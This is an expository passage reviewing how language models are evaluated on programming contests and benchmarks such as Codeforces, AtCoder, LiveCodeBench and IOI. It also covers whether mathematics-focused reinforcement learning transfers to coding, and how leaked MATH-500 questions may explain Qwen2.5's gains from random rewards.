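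When people and models are rated on one scale, a model's rating summarises its results against human contestants but is a poor guide to which problems it will solve. In the same data, 59% of o3's programs were correct for one problem rated 2900, but fewer than 1% were correct for another rated only 1700.

Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini's rating at its medium reasoning setting rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten, though it still solved no hard problems. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and access to a terminal. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that tools account for most of the remaining gap of nearly 400 points. Some of it may instead come from the reasoning setting, since o4-mini with one attempt rated 323 points higher at the high setting than at the medium one.

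A terminal lets a model compile its program and run the sample cases printed with the problem. The model can also write a slow, simple solution and check its fast one against it on small inputs. OpenAI found that o3 learned this last technique during training without anyone programming it in. Human contestants use all these methods, so a comparison with them should allow tools. Without tools, o3-mini's rejected submissions failed on the printed samples 45 more times than those of the human group, an error that a person can easily catch before submitting. Removing the terminal makes sense for testing what a model can work out unaided, but the resulting score supports a narrower claim than a contest rating does.

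*ICPC-Eval* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that counting independent attempts also misses a reasoning model's ability to reflect on its work. In a real contest, a contestant whose submission is rejected knows to look for a mistake and can build on that program in the next attempt.

How a test treats speed and which contests it uses can also change a model's rating. Codeforces rewards fast solutions. Zheng and colleagues ignored speed, and estimate that some developers gain 200 to 300 points by assuming that a model types instantly. OpenAI reduced this advantage by giving o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. o4-mini-high was rated 2235 on educational rounds, which use textbook methods, but 1840 on rounds that combine the two main divisions. OpenAI tested o3 on contests from the top division, including combined rounds,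 so easy problems probably did not inflate its rating.

Zheng and colleagues also found that o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900 on the most recent contests. They suggest that organisers may have begun to choose problems that models do badly on, to deter contestants from cheating with AI. If so, changes in the contests could lower a model's rating even if the model stayed the same.

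### Hidden tests

A score also depends on whether the hidden tests catch wrong programs. Suppose a model truly solves a share p of the problems, and the tests accept a share f of its incorrect programs. Its measured score is then p + (1 − p)f. If f is 10%, a model that solves 10% of problems scores 19%, and one that solves 60% scores 64%. Weak tests raise the weaker model's score more and make the two models look closer than they are.

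Tests can realistically accept about 10% of incorrect solutions. In *AetherCode*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built tests for 456 olympiad and collegiate contest problems and checked them against more than 30,000 human solutions. Their automatic system rejected 89.9% of the incorrect solutions. They then recruited 67 experienced contestants, who added tests until the suites rejected every incorrect solution in the collection and accepted every correct one. Models may make mistakes that the human solutions didn't contain, so the tests could still accept some incorrect solutions from models.

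Test quality cannot explain the dispute over o3. Zheng and colleagues used established contest judges such as Codeforces' own, and OpenAI checked that its grading closely matched Codeforces'. Weak tests are a greater concern for the older LiveCodeBench, whose creators generated tests semi-automatically. Wang and colleagues note that leading models scored above 80% on LiveCodeBench, while o4-mini-high scored 35.5% on their own benchmark, though its harder problems must account for much of the difference.

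AetherCode has a separate tier for problems that no human contestant solved during the contest. On this tier, o4-mini-high scored 3.8%, which looks like three correct programs in 80 attempts at 20 problems. So in 2025 a model could occasionally solve a problem that no contestant had solved.

### Finding an algorithm and implementing it

The medalists' error analysis is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems, because it compared o3-mini with people of similar rating. A model that makes fewer coding mistakes than those people must lose points elsewhere, or its rating would be higher. The greater number of faulty algorithms among o3-mini's errors therefore shows where it was relatively weak, but not that its reasoning was poor in absolute terms.

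Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, tested separately how well models devise an algorithm and how well they code it. They gave 19 models 83 ICPC-style problems from seven contests that the major contest sites do not host. In the first condition, the model wrote a program directly from the problem. In the second, it wrote an editorial, a plain-language explanation of the algorithm, and then coded it. In the third, it coded from an editorial written by the problem's setter or tester. Each model had one attempt.

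| Model | Problem only | Own editorial | Expert editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

Every model did better with an expert editorial, so some failures came from not finding the right algorithm. But the models still failed often even when told how to solve the problem. GPT-5 missed 27 of the 83 problems on its own and 14 with the editorial. On the hardest third of the problems, editorials raised the average score from 8.0% to 16.5%.

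This finding and the claim that implementation is a strength of models can both be true, despite the apparent conflict, because Zheng and colleagues compared a model's errors with people's, while Hadhoud and colleagues counted how often models failed outright. The experiment also does not separate the skills perfectly. An editorial leaves details for the reader to work out, and DeepSeek R1 did slightly better with its own explanations than with the experts', so scores with expert explanations are not a true upper limit.

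Claims about which topics require reasoning also depend on scoring. Zou and colleagues list dynamic programming, a technique that builds a solution from stored answers to smaller problems, among the models' weakest topics. GPT-5 solved 47% of these problems, against 72% of problems that mainly test implementation. Zheng and colleagues count dynamic programming among the models' strengths. The two papers probably disagree because Zou and colleagues compared raw pass rates, and dynamic programming problems tend to be hard. In LiveCodeBench Pro, their average difficulty rating is 2431, against 1827 for the whole set.

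Zheng and colleagues use two other topics to illustrate the problem. In their tests, o4-mini-high solved 75% of problems that require moving two markers through a list, but only 37% of those that require a segment tree, a structure for answering questions about ranges of data. After adjusting for difficulty, they rated the model 1923 on the list problems and 2495 on the segment tree problems, which reverses the order of the two topics.

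### From the ICPC to AtCoder

At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems, which would have won the contest. According to company accounts quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems and an experimental model solved the last, while a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. OpenAI's models could run code but had no internet access. ICPC scoring gives no partial credit, so subtasks cannot have helped, but the harness probably did. With one attempt at each problem, GPT-5 had solved only 67.5% of Hadhoud and colleagues' set, which came from regional contests and university exams.

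AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds a yearly final with two divisions. In the algorithm division, contestants look for efficient exact solutions. The heuristic division sets one open-ended problem with no perfect answer, and contestants compete for the best result they can find, so scores have no obvious ceiling. In 2025 OpenAI entered only the heuristic division because, according to Understanding AI, its models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division. It came second to Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that he finished about 9.5% ahead after ten hours. Before the next final, an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI won a regular four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people.

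In July 2026 OpenAI's system won both divisions. Its lead in the heuristic contest was so large that Dębiak guessed people would need at least a few more days to match its score. In the algorithm division it solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points. The best human score was 4,300, and two of the problems, including problem C, were solved by none of the 12 human finalists. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists 1,500 points for problem C and 2,500 for problem D. The runner-up's total is consistent with solving A, B and D, so the organisers seem to have misjudged the problems' difficulty even for people.

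The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) adds to the 2025 debate with Dębiak's description of AtCoder's algorithm finals as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement. Precise coding therefore cannot account for the win. The system solved A, B and C in under an hour, but needed about three hours for D and longer still for E. It combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that applied more computation during the contest. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the company could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

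These results supersede the 2025 finding that models remained well behind the best human competitors. They also count against the view that models do well mainly by assembling familiar templates. Zheng and colleagues had already asked whether better reasoning might at some point bring large gains on problems that need new insight.

It is unclear how much repeated attempts contributed to the July result. AtCoder judges programs during the contest and adds a five-minute penalty for each wrong one, but the penalty only breaks ties between contestants with equal scores. A system that is ahead on points therefore keeps its lead even after many failed submissions. Still, extra attempts help only if one of them is correct, and the model found solutions that none of the finalists found.

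The 2025 dispute over measurement continued in 2026. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 one attempt at each of three IOI tasks, at a medium reasoning setting, and compared it with contestants who had five hours and 50 submissions per task. The model had an advantage on only one task. In the same month, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 had reached the gold threshold on the 2026 IOI problems by working through several sessions of solving, reviewing and verifying. The first paper calls the evidence on AI and human programmers mixed, but it bases this partly on the score of zero that LiveCodeBench Pro reported in 2025.

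Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro have risen too. LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a page that collects results, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887. If it was tested under the same conditions as o4-mini-high, which scored 2116, it would have a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, compared with 0.6% for o4-mini-high. That assumption matters because allowing ten attempts instead of one raised o4-mini's rating by more than 500 points.

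### LiveCodeBench near its ceiling

The original LiveCodeBench shows the opposite distortion. It takes problems mainly from AtCoder and the interview-practice site LeetCode, and records when each appeared so that evaluators can limit a test to problems newer than the model's training data. LeetCode problems are generally easier than major contest problems and often ask for a single function. On September 1, 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI listed these scores in *LiveCodeBench* (2026), which it has since archived.

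| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.03% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 88.65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | 88.48% |

The best model scored only two points higher than one from February, although OpenAI's contest results had improved sharply in the meantime. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 also scored nearly the same on the benchmark, even though Claude Fable 5.1 costs about 13 times as much per word of input and output. Some of the differences could be due to chance. The benchmark's sixth version contains 1,055 problems, according to *SOD* (2026), a paper on training small models. A score of 90% on a set of that size has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

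The odds of success, which a ceiling should not compress, also barely changed, rising by a factor of only 1.24 (38 Elo points) as the score went from 88.48% to 90.52%. Either the later model is hardly better at this kind of problem, or the remaining failures have a different cause, such as faulty problems. If, for illustration, 8% of the problems had tests that reject correct programs, the highest achievable score would be 92%, and the two models would have solved 96.2% and 98.4% of the sound problems. Their odds of success on those problems would then differ by a factor of 2.4, or about 150 Elo points. Near the top of a benchmark, even a small share of faulty problems can hide most of a real improvement.

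The problems in the sixth version of LiveCodeBench date from May 2023 to April 2025, so models released in 2026 may well have trained on them. The version number also doesn't establish which problems a developer used. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports results for "LiveCodeBench v6" on 454 problems from August 2024 to May 2025, fewer than half as many as in the full set. Two developers' scores under the same name can therefore differ by more than the two points separating the leaders, simply because they tested on different problems.

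## Whether training on mathematics improves contest programming

By 2026 language models scored highly in both competition mathematics and contest programming. Because developers work on both subjects, these scores do not show that a single ability is responsible for both. A more direct test is to train a model on mathematics alone. If the two subjects draw on the same reasoning ability, the model's programming score should rise as well. Several groups have run this experiment on small models, with conflicting results.

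### Rewards from an automatic check

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model receives a reward whenever an automatic check accepts its answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, describe a typical version, developed at NVIDIA. At each step the model gets 128 problems and writes 8 or 16 answers to each. A program gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. The training software then compares each answer with the others in its group:

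A = (S − m) / s

S is the answer's reward, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and A is the answer's advantage. If the advantage is positive, the software makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer slightly more likely in future; if it is negative, slightly less likely. The changed model then answers the next batch.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward m is 0.25 and the standard deviation s is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem has no effect. The model therefore learns only from problems it solves some of the time. Chen and colleagues found that training on about 2,200 hard problems late in training raised their smaller model's AIME 2024 score from 62.2% to 65.9%, while training on the full set of 49,000 raised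 it only to 63.3%.

The reward depends on the check being right. For mathematics, a checker tests whether the model's final answer is equivalent to the known one. For code, the checker runs the model's program on a set of tests and gives the reward only if every test passes within the time limit. Checking 1,024 answers took Chen and colleagues 3.9 seconds in mathematics and 552 seconds in code.

Checks on code are also wrong more often than checks on numerical answers. Weak tests accept wrong programs, and faulty tests reject correct ones, for example when a problem has several valid outputs but the checker recognises only one. Suppose a model writes one correct program in 16, and the tests accept a tenth of the wrong ones. On average, training will reward 1.5 wrong programs for every correct one, so most of the rewarded programs will be wrong. In mathematics, a lucky guess or a faulty derivation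 can also give the right number, but this seldom happens.

Chen and colleagues mixed problems with both kinds of error into the training set. When tests rejected correct programs, the model stopped improving early. Weak tests made its score drop suddenly partway through training, perhaps because it had learned to ignore special cases or to write programs that were too slow. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) also found that learning was "slower and noisier" on 100 code problems than on 100 mathematics problems with the same training method. A weak result from training on code may therefore reflect poor rewards rather than a lack of shared ability.

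### Studies of transfer between mathematics and code

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found that mathematics training usually lowered coding scores. They used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B: a base model trained to predict text, and an instruct model trained further to follow instructions. They trained each on 10,000 mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR collection, on 10,000 Countdown puzzles (combining given numbers to reach a target), or on both. They tested coding with HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, and the average of the two scores fell in all six experiments.

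Chen and colleagues got the opposite result: training on mathematics improved coding. They started from distilled models, which had learned from solutions written by a much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. They trained these models on 49,000 mathematics problems, some of them from DeepScaleR, and tested coding mainly on LiveCodeBench. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a stronger distilled model and again found a gain.

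The table shows coding scores before and after mathematics training. The results for Li and colleagues are those with DeepScaleR alone. LiveCodeBench v5 here means problems from August 2024 to February 2025, and v6 means those from February to May 2025.

| Study | Starting model | Coding test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7B base | HumanEval | 70.1% | 82.0% |
| | | MBPP | 64.8% | 39.2% |
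| | 7B instruct | HumanEval | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| | | MBPP | 62.8% | 53.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 7B distilled | LiveCodeBench v5 | 37.6% | 44.4% |
| | | LiveCodeBench v6 | 34.1% | 37.6% |
| | 14B distilled | LiveCodeBench v5 | 53.1% | 58.6% |
| | | LiveCodeBench v6 | 47.9% | 50.9% |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | 7B distilled | LiveCodeBench v5 | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| | | LiveCodeBench v6 | 43.8% | 48.0% |

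(7B and 14B are the models' sizes, in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.)

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, in the related skill of choosing the best of several solutions. They gave it up to 16 candidate solutions to a problem and rewarded it for picking a correct one. They trained one copy on mathematics and another on code. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct when Qwen3-1.7B had also written the candidates. HMMT is another school mathematics competition, and the last row is the score of a selector that picks a correct candidate whenever there is one.

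| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.75% | 38.33% | 26.67% | 34.72% |
| Trained on mathematics | 65.00% | 54.17% | 36.25% | 36.45% |
| Trained on code | 57.08% | 44.58% | 26.25% | 36.84% |
| Perfect | 70.00% | 60.00% | 53.33% | 45.59% |

Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that mathematics training helps with code but code training helps little with mathematics. This holds when each gain is compared with the gain from training in the same subject. Mathematics training produced about four fifths of the gain on code that code training did, while code training produced about half of the gain that mathematics training did on AIME 2024, two fifths on AIME 2025 and none on HMMT. In percentage points, however, code training raised the AIME scores by 8.3 and 6.3, while mathematics training raised the code score by only 1.7. Code training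 also closed 39% of the gap to a perfect selector on AIME 2024, compared with 16% for mathematics training on LiveCodeBench. Code training barely improved selection on code itself, so it was a weak test of how much better coding might help with mathematics.

### Why the results differ

Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used DeepScaleR, so the training problems are unlikely to explain why their results conflict. The format of the answers is a more likely explanation. After DeepScaleR training, the base model gained 12 points on HumanEval and lost 26 on MBPP. A real loss of programming ability should have lowered both scores. The MBPP prompts included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts included none, so the model may have stopped following the pattern of the examples.

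Training on Countdown did even more damage, cutting the base model's HumanEval score from 70.1% to 23.8%. But when Li and colleagues trained the model on Countdown and DeepScaleR together, it scored 66.5%. If learning mathematics displaced programming ability, training on twice as many mathematics problems should not have prevented most of the loss. It is more likely that training on Countdown alone taught the model one narrow way of answering.

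Their logic puzzle results also suggest that answer format affected the scores. The base model solved 0.27% of one set, called Zebra, before further training, about 21% after either kind of mathematics training, and 31% after code training. A jump this large from training on unrelated material suggests that the model had mainly learned to present its answers properly. Code training lowered the base model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 56.4% to 50.8%, but raised the instruct model's from 69.0% to 72.0%. Li and colleagues read the base model's answers and found inconsistent formats that kept the scoring program from extracting the result.

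The starting model probably matters too, though instruction tuning alone doesn't explain the difference. With DeepScaleR, the instruct model's average coding score fell by 7.1 points and the base model's by 6.9. The distilled models had already been trained on long written reasoning. Liu, Yang and colleagues' starting model had been trained on solutions to 136,000 coding problems and 247,000 mathematics problems. A model that can already turn long reasoning into a program can use better reasoning when it codes.

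The effects of longer training and longer answers are harder to separate. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained in stages, first limiting answers to about 8,000 tokens, then 16,000, then more. After 1,200 steps of the first stage, the LiveCodeBench v5 score was 48.4%, slightly below its starting point, and most of the later gain came in the second stage. Li and colleagues kept the limit at 8,192 tokens throughout, so they may have missed the stage that helps. But their models had not learned to write long solutions and may rarely have reached the limit.

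The coding tests also differ, and mathematical reasoning can help less with short Python tasks than with contest problems. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train a base model and a distilled model of the same size on the same problems and give both the same coding tests.

### How much carries over

Mathematics training seems to improve distilled models' contest programming. The gains are modest, and the two LiveCodeBench sets together contain only about 450 problems, but scores rose in all six comparisons involving these models.

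If AIME and LiveCodeBench measured one ability equally well, training should raise the odds of success by similar factors on both. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, mathematics training multiplied the odds on AIME 2025 by 1.7 for both model sizes, but those on LiveCodeBench v5 by only 1.3 for the smaller model and 1.25 for the larger. A wider spread of difficulty in LiveCodeBench could shrink its factor somewhat. If that doesn't explain the gap, part of the improvement carried over to programming and part was limited to mathematics.

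Some of what the models learned about code did not carry over to mathematics. After the mathematics stage, Chen and colleagues trained the smaller model on contest programming problems. Its LiveCodeBench v5 score rose another 7.4 points, to 51.8%, while its AIME 2025 score slipped from 52.5% to 51.7%. But the mathematics training may already have produced the easy gains on AIME. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, found that code training improved AIME scores when no mathematics training came before it.

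Accounts also differ on which programming problems benefit. Chen and colleagues found gains in every topic, with the largest in mathematical ones such as counting and combinatorics. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that difficulty mattered more than topic, and that gains tended to be largest on problems the model already solved fairly often. A general rise in ability would produce something like this pattern, because floor effects hide gains on the hardest problems. Liu, Wang and colleagues also report that the trained models organised their answers better and took more care with edge cases. These habits could help with both subjects without any new knowledge of mathematics or programming.

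Supervised training on mathematics, in which a model imitates worked solutions instead of earning rewards for its own, can leave a much larger gap between mathematics and programming scores. Chen and colleagues list a 14B model, OpenMath-Nemotron, that had this training in mathematics only. It scored 63.0% on AIME 2025 but 19.3% on LiveCodeBench v5. The distilled 14B model scored 50.2% on AIME 2025 and 53.1% on LiveCodeBench v5. This is not a controlled experiment because the two models were trained differently, but it shows that a model can be good at competition mathematics and poor at contest programming.

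### NVIDIA's specialised contest models

In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, another NVIDIA group (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on contest programming itself. They collected 22,000 problems from online sites and two decades of contests, and removed any that appeared in the 2025 IOI, the 2025 ICPC World Finals or LiveCodeBench Pro.

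The small model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. It was trained first on 1.2 million solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in three passes, and then by reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems. The large model has 550 billion parameters. It was trained on about 478,000 solutions in one pass, with no reinforcement learning on contest problems. Both models then used a procedure called GenCorrect, which generates up to 200 programs for a problem, submits 10 dissimilar ones, and gives the model the scores and its best programs before the next round. Five rounds use up the IOI's limit of 50 submissions.

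| Model and stage | LiveCodeBench Pro | ICPC 2025 | IOI 2025 (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before training | 17.6% | 16.9% | 130 |
| Small, after imitation | 70.7% | 47.3% | 280 |
| Small, after reinforcement learning | 71.6% | 51.0% | 291 |
| Small, with GenCorrect | – | 9.4 of 12 solved | 468 |
| Large, before training | 72.6% | 54.0% | 273 |
| Large, after imitation | 74.5% | 57.4% | 304 |
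| Large, with GenCorrect | – | 9.6 of 12 solved | 502 |

Except in the GenCorrect rows, these are average scores for one sampled answer. The IOI gold threshold was 438.3.

Imitation produced nearly all of the small model's improvement. Reinforcement learning added only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench Pro. When the model was trained without imitation first, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised its IOI score only from 21.7% to 24.9% of the available points. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the reward was too sparse, since a solution could be up to 255,000 tokens long and received only a single 1 or 0 at the end.

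The large model's teacher was a poor match, so its gain of only 1.9 points doesn't show that the model had reached a limit. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 69.5% on LiveCodeBench Pro, which was lower than the large model's score before training. When Ficek and colleagues switched to solutions from GLM-5.2, which was better at the IOI problems, the large model's single-answer score was 59.4% of the IOI points, compared with 50.7% with the original teacher.

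They unofficially entered a version of this model in the 2026 IOI during the live contest. It scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human contestant and a gold threshold of 361.12. The system had the contestants' time limits, no internet access and 50 submissions per problem, but it ran on up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors. To fit more attempts into the time limits, the team stored the model's numbers less precisely. On the 2025 problems, this lowered the single-answer score from 59.4% to 52.8% but made the model generate text 3.7 times as fast. Five later runs of the standard GenCorrect procedure on the 2026 problems scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so the lead did not depend on one lucky run, although the lowest score was just below the best human's.

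#### The small model before training

The small model started out fairly good at reasoning in general. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that it scored 89.1% on AIME 2025 and 73.0% on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, both without tools. It also scored 68.3% on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025, compared with 17.6% on LiveCodeBench Pro.

The contest problems are harder, which must explain some of this gap, and the programming language may explain some too. LiveCodeBench Pro uses C++, while developers often run the ordinary LiveCodeBench in Python, as Chen and colleagues did. If the model was less proficient in C++, imitation could have raised its score quickly without improving its algorithms, and most of the gain did come in the first of the three passes. Counting how many of its early programs failed to compile would help settle this.

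The untrained model could already do more than it showed in a single attempt. With 200 attempts, keeping the best result on each subtask, it earned 272 IOI points, almost as many as the trained model earned with one attempt. Training therefore made occasional successes much more common. It also let the model solve new problems or subtasks, since the trained model earned 461 points with 200 attempts.

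Ficek and colleagues tested the trained models only on contest programming, and they caution that their findings may not hold elsewhere. Their results don't show whether the small model got better or worse at mathematics and science, or stayed the same. The jump from 17.6% to 71.6% is therefore not evidence that its general reasoning improved or that contest programming is separate from general reasoning. Retesting the model on AIME 2025 and GPQA would help, though AIME has little room left to show a gain.

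Whatever ability produced the untrained model's 89.1% on AIME was not enough for good results under programming contest conditions without training on contest solutions.

### What an experiment adds to a correlation

Mathematics and programming scores could correlate strongly across models even if the two abilities were unrelated, because a developer with more computing power and better data can improve both separately. Scores could also correlate weakly despite a shared ability, if some developers concentrate on mathematics and others on code. A training experiment avoids both problems by comparing a model with its own earlier version. Chen and colleagues' models got better at code after training only on mathematics, and the developer's size or budget could not have caused that improvement.

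An experiment can also show whether training on mathematics improves code more than training on code improves mathematics. A correlation can't show this because it is the same in both directions. The comparison requires training of similar strength in both subjects, which is difficult because code rewards are noisy.

Transfer from mathematics to programming doesn't show what the two subjects share. It could be reasoning, the habit of checking one's work, or only the ability to finish a long answer within the limit and present it correctly. Campbell and Fiske warned that test scores can correlate because the tests share a method, and the same caution applies to training. Transfer within one small model also doesn't settle whether the general ability seen across models is deep or a by-product of how developers train them.

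Whether training appears to transfer also depends on which test researchers use. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a small model on 100 simple games and found that its accuracy on a varied set of reasoning problems rose from 56.0% to 63.5%, slightly above the 62.3% reached after mathematics training. On competition mathematics, the game-trained model's score barely changed, from 78.6% to 78.4%.

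## Qwen2.5 and MATH-500: gains from leaked test questions

A rise in a model's score after training doesn't always mean that the training taught it something. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, by rewarding its answers at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo mostly gained nothing from random rewards, or got worse.

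Qwen's advantage over the other models on MATH-500 could mean that it learns mathematics unusually well or that its training data included the test questions.

### Training with random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, sampling 16 answers to each training problem, and varied only the rule for rewarding an answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

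| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points, and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

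In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the benefit of coin flips to clipping, a limit built into the training algorithm. Without it, random increases and decreases in the answers' probabilities should cancel out. The software makes several updates from each batch of answers. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its value at the start of the batch, clipping blocks any change that would move it further but allows changes that move it back.

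Under clipping, a token with a starting probability of 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%, so random increases tend not to last. A token that starts at 85% would have a limit of 102%, which it can't reach, so the limit never applies. Over many updates, the model therefore does more of what it already tended to do. Random rewards gave no reliable gain when clipping was switched off.

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so training with them can only bring out something the model already has. Researchers disagree about whether they brought out memorized answers or a useful way of solving problems in Qwen.

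### Completing a question from its opening words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization without access to the training data. They gave each model the first 60% of a question and let it continue, always choosing the most likely next token. They then checked whether the continuation matched the missing 40% word for word, and whether it went on to include the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that met each condition, in that order.

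| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 / 53.6 | 21.2 / 30.8 | 3.8 / 2.4 |
| AMC | 42.2 / 43.4 | 33.7 / 24.1 | 0 / 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 / 13.3 | 13.3 / 6.7 | 0 / 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 / 2.9 | 0.4 / 2.6 | 0 / 1.1 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 / 2.0 | 0 / 3.0 | 0 / 1.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly supplied the endings of 54.6% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Llama's low rate suggests that a model can rarely guess these endings, so the result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is strong evidence that its training data included many of the questions. It supplied no correct endings for questions from the two benchmarks that appeared after its release.

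Correct answers to shortened questions are weaker evidence of a leak, because part of a question is sometimes enough to work out or guess the answer. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct solved 43.6% of the full MATH-500 questions and 15.0% of the shortened ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also unlikely to score high on shortened LiveMathBench questions, because the benchmark is so hard that the model solved only 7% of the full ones.

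A low completion rate doesn't show that a model is free of contamination. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, but Qwen3-14B, the version with further training for chat, completed only 7.4%. The further training cannot have removed the questions from the original data, but it probably taught the model to reply to a text instead of continuing it. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes the same problem with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked to continue a document without further context, both replied as an assistant more than 92% of the time, so their scores gave no evidence about contamination.

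### Newly generated problems

Completion tests can show that a model has seen a question, but not that this exposure explains its gain from random rewards. To test that explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate problems that Qwen could not have seen. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into random calculations with 1 to 20 operations. They trained models on 700 problems with five operations and tested them on another 300, then repeated the experiment with ten operations.

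Many of the answers have long decimals, so a model would almost never have earned a reward for an exact match. Wu and colleagues instead graded the correct reward by how close the answer was:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the true answer. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero.) If the true answer is 100 and the model gives 99.5, it loses 0.25 for the absolute error and 0.0025 for the relative error, so its reward is about 0.75.

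With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards and rewards for common wrong answers produced at most small, unstable gains on problems with five operations, and these gains faded on problems with ten. When Wu and colleagues reversed the correct reward, performance collapsed. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never beat its own best of 16, even with correct rewards.

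Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked questions, rather than Qwen's mathematical strength, explain the gain on MATH-500. Their experiment used long calculations, which are too different from MATH-500 to rule out mathematical strength. A clean comparison test should match the benchmark in everything except whether the model could have seen the questions in training, but competition problems require much more than long calculations. An approach that helps with word problems might be useless for working out a sum to several decimal places.

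GSM1k, the fresh set of grade-school problems on which models did worse than on GSM8K, matched its original more closely. But even close rewrites can differ in difficulty. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) deliberately contaminated some models and compared accuracy on original and paraphrased questions. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Contaminated models showed no larger a drop, because paraphrasing had made the questions harder for every model. The paper corrected for this by subtracting the drop measured in a clean model of the same family. The method then flagged between 62% and 86% of the models in each contaminated group, and none of those trained only on the benchmarks' separate training questions. The correction requires a clean version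 of the model, which outsiders don't have for Qwen2.5.

### What the untrained model could already do

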